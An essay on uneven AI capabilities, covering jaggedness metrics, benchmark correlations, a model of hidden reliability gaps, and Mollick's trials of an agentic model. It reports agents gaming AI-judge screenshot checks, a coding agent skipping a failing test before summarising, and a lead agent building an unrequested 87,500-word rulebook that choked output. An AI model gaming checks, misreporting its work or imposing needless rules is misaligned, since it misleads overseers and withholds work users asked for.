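| | Maths (AIME 2025) | Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Average | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
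| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

By this measure the newer model was better and less jagged. The researchers offered the numbers only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are too few to describe a whole model. The result also depends on the comparison group. The maths scores are relative to experts, and a comparison with ordinary adults would have made both models look more jagged.

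If an AI were more than three standard deviations above people at every task, the cap would set all its values to 3 and $J$ would be 0, however much its abilities varied. Pueyo's blob, which is ragged but covers all human abilities, would then count as perfectly smooth. That is defensible if jaggedness matters only where AI might fall short of people, but it makes $J$ a poor guide to differences among superhuman abilities.

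Morris and colleagues treat AGI as a minimum level that all of a system's abilities must reach, though some may far exceed it. They suspect that very jagged AI will tend to complement workers, whereas smoother AI may change little until it becomes good and cheap enough to replace them entirely. Nobody has tested this yet, but if it is right, a falling $J$ would be an early warning for labour markets.

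### Why benchmark scores look so smooth

Benchmark results seem to contradict the idea that AI abilities are uneven. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single index, and a model's index score predicts its results on the individual benchmarks well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one statistical dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores, and models that do well on it tend to do well on everything. A much smaller second dimension favours models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and maths. Anthropic's Claude models came top on it, hence "Claudiness". In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, and still 0.68 between those from different categories.

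Both findings can be true at once. A general factor means that a model which beats other models at one task usually beats them at other tasks too. Jaggedness means that a single model does much better at some tasks than at others. Suppose three successive models score 10, 20 and 30 on memory and 70, 80 and 90 on maths. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences between the models, yet every model scores 60 points higher on maths than on memory.

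Real AI systems seem to share weaknesses. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems on 18 abilities and found larger differences between abilities than between model families.

A general factor is weak evidence that AI is general in the sense people usually mean when they argue about AGI. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities rather than the number of abilities. Epoch AI also notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which may raise the correlations.

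Epoch AI suggested checking whether scores on an unusual new benchmark would follow the same general factor. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) provides a good candidate. It tested 18 models on eight aspects of teamwork and scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, so that a low score would reflect poor teamwork rather than lack of ability. The flagship models still did best overall, as a general factor would predict. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.0 overall and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 30.6. But when a teammate pressed for its own share of a deal and threatened to leave, Opus scored 8 out of 100 and Nemotron scored 53.

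For forecasting, the cause of the general factor matters more than its size. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve them all. The benchmark data look much the same either way, though Epoch AI took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Mollick's reverse salients also fit the contingent world, because laboratories have to work on each weakness deliberately. In a deep world, weak abilities would improve along with the rest, and Pueyo's picture would be closer to the truth.

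### Toner's case for lasting jaggedness

Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the unevenness could last a long time. She gave four reasons in an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*.

- **Checking the answer.** Developers can train a model intensively on problems where a computer can tell right from wrong, as in maths and coding. It is much harder to define success in business strategy, or in planning a child's summer camps.
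- **Supplying the context.** A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model. A colleague of Toner's who manages grants has to know which guidance is out of date, which awkward web portal to use and whom to ask for an exception.
- **Facing opponents.** A scientist using AI in the lab has nobody trying to trick it. A military user does, and so does a company whose agents read the open web.
- **Working with physical things.** Even jobs that people could do by video call may depend on hands-on experience. Toner doubted that an AI without such experience could match a scientist with decades in the laboratory who gives advice over Zoom.

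Toner argued that the order in which abilities arrive affects who gains power and who has time to adapt, so forecasters shouldn't consider only the endpoint. She did not conclude that progress would be slow or that AI would never surpass people at most things.

Toner allowed that people who expect AI to eventually do AI research and repair its own weaknesses might be right. But her first reason suggests a limit. An automated researcher also needs some way to tell whether a new model has become better at business strategy, and running more experiments doesn't by itself provide one. Her second reason looks easier to overcome when the missing context is in documents that an agent can find, but much harder when it exists only in relationships between people.

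### When the organisation is the bottleneck

A year after his post on bottlenecks, Mollick was finding bottlenecks in companies. Executives kept telling him that a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, but were causing political infighting instead of a company-wide boom. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, blamed much of this on "single-player" AI, in which one person works with one AI or directs many agents. Giving 10,000 employees a powerful AI each creates 10,000 private accounts without giving the company an organisational advantage.

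With his wife and collaborator Lilach Mollick, he set out four alternatives, which Hoeijmakers (2026) summarises in *Learning to work together with AI*:

| | Keeps the existing structure | Changes the structure |
|---|---|---|
| **AI takes part in the work** | *Teammate*: AI joins an existing team | *Dark and twilight factories*: agents run whole projects, with little or some human involvement |
| **AI is shared infrastructure** | *Shared skills*: people work individually with AI but draw on collective knowledge | *Organisational operating system*: the company coordinates its work through AI |

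Using an agent as a teammate exposed a weakness that tests of individual models had largely missed. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. By Mollick's account, it got a lot of work done. But when someone casually asked how a poster was coming along, the agent shared an unfinished draft that its owner hadn't wanted anyone to see. When an engineering lead told the agent in front of the whole team to be quiet, it replied privately and asked for such feedback to go "offline".

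The agent had a separate memory for each team, so storing information was evidently not enough to teach it the unwritten rules. The study can't show how common such blunders were, because Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 users about their experiences and did not set out to measure performance.

Wu and colleagues' teamwork benchmark supports the same conclusion. Frontier models almost always refused unsafe shortcuts but reached the best overall deal in only 14% of conflicts. Their teammates were scripts and other AI models, so the results are indirect evidence of how models work with people.

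The bottleneck has therefore only partly moved from the model to the organisation. Companies haven't decided what role an AI should have, and the AI is poor at working that out. If the organisation now limits results more than the model does, firms using the same model should get very different results, and a better model should help the tiny teams more than the company around them. Executives' stories fit that prediction, but testing it requires figures on company output.

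Part of the missing work is finding the frontier, which is slow. MIT Sloan reports on researchers who observed employees building AI tools for whole organisations. The employees spent much of their time learning by trial and error what AI could reliably do, and had to keep adapting as the models changed. Their managers often didn't notice this work. A company that gives nobody time for it may blame the model for failures that its own experts could have found.

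## When can an AI's work be trusted if its weak spots are hard to predict?

Published scores are averages over many tasks, so they don't show which tasks fall inside the frontier, and employees have to find out by trial and error. A user needs to know the system's *local reliability*, meaning how often it is right on the kind of task at hand.

Suppose two AI systems both score 90% on a test. One is erratic and gets each question right nine times out of ten. The other is patchy, always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Asking the erratic system five times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy to over 99%. Repetition wouldn't help the patchy system, so its users have to know which questions not to give it. Users can't tell from the score which kind of system they have.

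### Gaps that users can't see

The economist Joshua Gans built a theory around this problem. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates everything else by drawing a straight line between the two nearest answers it knows. The true answers drift at random between those points, so the estimate is usually a bit off. For a task $x$ between the known points $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$, the expected squared error is:

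$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{(x-x_i)(x_{i+1}-x)}{x_{i+1}-x_i}$$

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. For example, the error halfway across a gap of length 8 is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2. The average error over a whole gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Users see the AI's overall quality but not the gaps. Gans compares them to people crossing a bridge with alternating 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but 20% of the walking distance is on short spans and 80% is on long ones, so the average that walkers experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. Similarly, long gaps cover more of the line of tasks, so a task picked at random is more likely to fall into one.

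This can reverse a decision about whether to use the AI. Gans values each use at 1 minus the error divided by $q$, where $q$ is the amount of error the job can tolerate, and sets the value of not using AI at 0. With a $q$ of 1, the bridge works out like this:

| | Average error | Average value per task |
|---|---|---|
| Naive average that counts each gap once | 0.83 | +0.17 |
| Relying on the AI for every task | 1.13 | −0.13 |
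| Relying on it only in the short gaps | 0.33 where used | +0.13 |

A user can lose by relying on the AI everywhere even when the naive average makes it look worth using. A user who could see the gaps would gain from the same AI by using it for a fifth of the tasks. If the known points are scattered completely at random, the distortion is larger, and users encounter twice the error that the naive average suggests.

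Gans also argues that jaggedness persists with scaling. Doubling the number of known points shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80% of the walk on the longer ones. However, the average error falls to 0.57, low enough that relying on the AI for everything is worthwhile when $q$ is 1. It still isn't worthwhile for a job where only half as much error is acceptable. An AI that is safe to use unchecked for a first draft can therefore be unsafe for a contract.

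The model is not based on data, and it assumes that tasks arrive evenly along the line. Real requests probably cluster around subjects that people have written a lot about, which give AI the most to learn from. Most users would then meet fewer gaps than Gans calculates, while researchers working on new questions would meet more.

The surgeon riddle is harder to explain with Gans's model, in which an AI is most accurate close to what it already knows. o3 failed on the altered riddle, apparently because it was so close to a familiar one. Two questions can look alike and have very different answers, so a user can't find every gap by asking how unusual a task is.

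Users can still learn which tasks an AI does well by using it, though Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways. This knowledge is most useful while the AI is too unreliable to use unchecked, and less useful once it is good enough to use for everything.

### The same question, a hundred times

Mollick had already helped measure the variation in performance that an average score leaves out. The remark about wording in *On Jagged AGI* came from *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a study by his group at Wharton. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions are hard enough that people with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65% right.

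Most tests ask each question once. The researchers asked each one 100 times under each of four wordings, with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible. They then counted a question as passed by three different standards. This table shows how far the models beat a guesser's 25% under the standard wording:

| Standard for passing a question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right all 100 times | 5.1 points (not significant) | 4.5 points (not significant) |
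| Right at least 90 times | 11.1 points | 7.6 points (not significant) |
| Right at least 51 times | 21.7 points | 14.1 points |

Both models are long out of date, and neither reasoned through a problem before answering, so their scores don't describe current models. The method is still useful because it shows that the same model can look competent or hopeless on the same test, depending on how much inconsistency the tester accepts. The loosest standard is enough for someone who can ask several times and take the majority answer, but someone who asks once and can't risk a mistake needs the strictest.

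The comparison with guessing is harsher than it looks, though, because the 25% figure assumes a person who guesses once per question and then sticks to that guess. Someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never be right 100 times in a row.

Wording made a large difference to accuracy on individual questions. GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 percentage points on one question between "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question", and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These are the extremes out of 198 comparisons, but with 100 runs on each side, gaps of that size aren't due to chance. The differences cancelled out across the whole test, leaving no significant difference in GPT-4o's overall results.

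Telling the models how to format their answers had a more consistent effect. Without that instruction, the share of questions the model got right every time fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. At the 51% standard, the instruction made no significant difference to either model. It seems to have made the models steadier without changing which answer they usually gave.

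Mollick's remark was therefore only partly right. Politeness hardly changed the overall score, but it could change the answer to any one question. Nobody could predict which questions it would affect, so the stable average is of little use to someone asking only one.

### Checking work nobody watched

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but by September 2025 Mollick was getting whole analyses and spreadsheets from AI. In *On Working with Wizards*, published on One Useful Thing, he described how hard these were to check. He compared the newest systems to wizards because they turned a vague request into impressive work without showing how they did it.

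Mollick gave GPT-5 Pro the paper that had launched his academic career, and asked it to criticise the methods and apply better ones. The paper had taken him over a year, and many experts had read it closely before a major journal published it. In under ten minutes, the AI reported that it had rerun parts of the analysis and found a small error nobody had caught, a mismatch between numbers in two tables. Mollick confirmed the error but couldn't confirm that the AI had run all the other tests it listed.

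Mollick also had Claude Opus 4.1 turn a teaching spreadsheet about a desk manufacturer into one about a cheese shop. It did this well and fixed two of its own mistakes, though he would have assumed fewer business days in a year. When NotebookLM made a video from his book and about 140 newsletter posts, he checked it several times and found every number correct.

Mollick could check these jobs because he was an expert in all three. He worried about everyone else, since "competence and opacity rise together" and people need AI most for work they can't verify. When they hand that work over, they also lose the practice that would teach them to judge it. He recommended "provisional trust", which means asking whether a result is useful enough for its purpose rather than whether it is completely correct.

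In Gans's terms, $q$ depends on the purpose. The advice works when a mistake does little harm or quickly becomes obvious, as when a wrong turn from a GPS ends in a dead end, but it works badly when the mistake stays hidden. A clean record doesn't help much until it is long, because an AI that failed at 63% of its jobs would still get three in a row right about one time in twenty.

One reader objected that the opacity is a design choice. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, displays its steps as it works, and the reader often caught it giving up on a failing test and moving on to the summary. Displaying the steps does remedy the problem for people who can follow them. Mollick had already written in the post that he would need to be an expert in many fields to make sense of them, and the steps an AI reports may be only a summary of what it did.

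In One Useful Thing's *what it feels like to work with mythos*, from June 2026, Mollick described a larger job, updating an 1881 map of travel times. The AI used other agents to collect data on more than 2,200 flights, along with rail timetables and road speeds, and launched more agents to test its code. Mollick himself noticed that the times for many remote places, such as those in Greenland, were only estimates.

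### The trials of November 2026

Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its public release and wrote about it on 9 November. He wanted his trials to show what gaps remained if, as he thought, simple errors were no longer the problem.

Mollick asked Fable for the most impressive thing he could share with readers, and on its first attempt it wrote a short film entirely in code, with a twist ending. A day later, Turner (2026) adapted the prompt for his own newsletter in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*. In about 15 minutes, Fable built him a web page that writes a sentence as DNA, breaks it into short, error-ridden fragments and reassembles it. This suggests the film wasn't a fluke of early access, though one retry isn't a controlled test.

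As a hardware test, Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. The keyboard had a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed, so Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and worked out how to use each part. It then wrote six games, including one about cracking a safe with the knob, and they worked on the first try.

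The business trial was less clear-cut. Mollick wanted a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year while taking 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and asked permission to start sending those governments records requests.

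Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students. Fable put the chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped the trial there because he feared the business would take customers' money without giving them enough in return, and he suspected it would need a few hours of human work a week. The trial therefore tested the plan but not the running of the business.

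W. H. Auden taught the literature course at the University of Michigan in 1941 and assigned 6,000 pages of reading. Fable made a website covering the 35 major works on the reading list, with annotations drawn from Auden's published criticism. Fable used some agents to criticise every word and others to check the facts against the sources. Mollick checked the site with help from other AI models and found no major errors.

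The problems were matters of taste. After Mollick rejected the joyless first version, Fable produced a childish game about ringing bells. When he asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident readings that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Each problem took minutes to fix, but Fable hadn't detected any of them. Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame the AI, his own instructions or a difference in taste.

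### A rulebook nobody asked for

新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), an account of the post from a Chinese technology outlet, describes two more trials that ran longer. In one, Fable wrote an original research paper on entrepreneurship. On a first reading, it was better than what Mollick would expect from a second-year PhD student. The commentator Mowshowitz also called it interesting and useful in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). But Fable responded to each criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages.

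In the other trial, Mollick had Fable direct teams of agents that built 3D worlds purely from code, such as a denim valley with a mile-long zip opening through it. The teams made 328 worlds in two days. The quality varied. Three teams separately built a cyclone of animals, one of reindeer, one of manta rays and one of storks. Mollick told them to stop building new worlds and polish the ones they had.

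The agents turned "polish" into a contest. A new version of a world had to beat the old one on 12 test screenshots, which a panel of AI judges compared without knowing which was which. Teams soon learned to fix only what appeared in the screenshots. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, and by the next morning the rulebook had 84 sections. Each new problem led to another rule, and none was removed. Twelve days later it had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and just reading it used up a good part of an agent's working memory.

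Publishing a world now took about a day. The idea needed approval, three AI judges had to look at the result, and another check compared the code with the whole rulebook. Output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to about ten. Mollick had asked for some of that drop, but not for the bureaucracy. He had Fable set up a separate team of agents as outside consultants. Their report was too long and dense for him to read closely, but output rose to more than 30 worlds a day, with most of the quality checks still in place.

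Every rule answered a real problem, so an agent considering them one at a time had a reason to keep each one. Only an agent that weighed the rules as a whole against the purpose of the project would have stopped. Fable had critics, fact-checkers or judges on nearly every job, but they looked for faults and patched them. According to 新智元, only Mollick asked whether the work had become too long, too repetitive or no fun. He considers knowing when one's own work isn't good enough a large part of expertise.

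The consultants were also Fable, which complicates that diagnosis. Once Mollick told them to examine the process from outside, they found changes that seem to have worked. Fable could apparently deal with the problem but didn't look for it on its own, much as models often read an altered riddle correctly after a warning. If so, a scheduled outside review might close part of the gap without a better model.

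Mollick accepted part of the blame because his vague instruction to polish had led to the rulebook. He also pointed out that if building a bureaucracy ruled out general intelligence, many people would not qualify either.

### Have the simple errors gone?

This evidence comes from one expert user with early access, who chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself. Downes found the demonstrations convincing but couldn't afford to run Fable long enough to test them. Nobody gave human experts the same vague requests, so the trials don't show whether a web designer would have made the Auden course less dreary at the first attempt. But people can try the games, the website and the worlds, which is enough to show that Fable can do long and varied work from very short instructions.

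The claim that the gaps have moved from errors to taste is weaker, because errors are harder to spot than poor taste. A reader can tell within a minute that a website is dull, but finding a wrong date among 35 literary works, or a misread agenda among those of 201 local governments, could take days. Mollick uses other AI models as checkers, but they help less than a human expert would if the models share weaknesses, as Prunty and colleagues' profiles suggest they do. Simple errors have surely become rarer, but part of the apparent shift may be that the remaining errors are harder to find.

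A little outside evidence suggests that judgment is a weak spot. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 beats the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 on most benchmarks but trails it on two where a judge rates the finished work, and he prefers Opus for editing. However, this evidence only compares the models with each other, not with a person.

### Which of the famous failures are dated?

Older lists of AI's weak spots include failures at more basic tasks. Mollick's book *Co-Existence* describes tasks outside the frontier, such as reliably counting the objects in a picture and saying "I don't know". The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review published that February, also calls AI abilities "jagged" and cites trouble with counting objects, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

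Of these weaknesses, difficulty recovering from errors looks the most outdated. 新智元 reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. More than 1,000 agents worked on it for eight days. The result boots on a laptop and has drivers, file storage and a login screen. A project that long would collapse if agents couldn't recover from ordinary mistakes. But the rulebook shows that agents can fix one mistake after another and still lose sight of the goal.

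Physical reasoning has improved but is still a weakness. According to Anthropic's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Fable 5.2 outperformed other leading models and most specialised systems at controlling a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Controlling a robot in a simulation is easier than controlling one in a real kitchen.

It is harder to judge whether an AI can be trusted to count objects in pictures, because none of Mollick's November trials tested this. Counting the letters in a word is a solved problem, but it is a different skill.

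Saying "I don't know" matters most for trust, because an AI that reliably did so would show users where its gaps are. Mollick describes how, in September 2026, Fable 5.1 labelled the books in Umberto Eco's library as certain, guesses or unknown, and drew fog over the bookcases that no camera had reached. So AIs no longer always fail to admit what they don't know. But two months later the newer model was interpreting poems for the Auden course with unjustified confidence. The library labels are useful only if they are accurate, and someone could test them by checking a sample of each kind against the real shelves. If the books marked "certain" were nearly always in the right place and the guesses often weren't, a user would know which ones to check.
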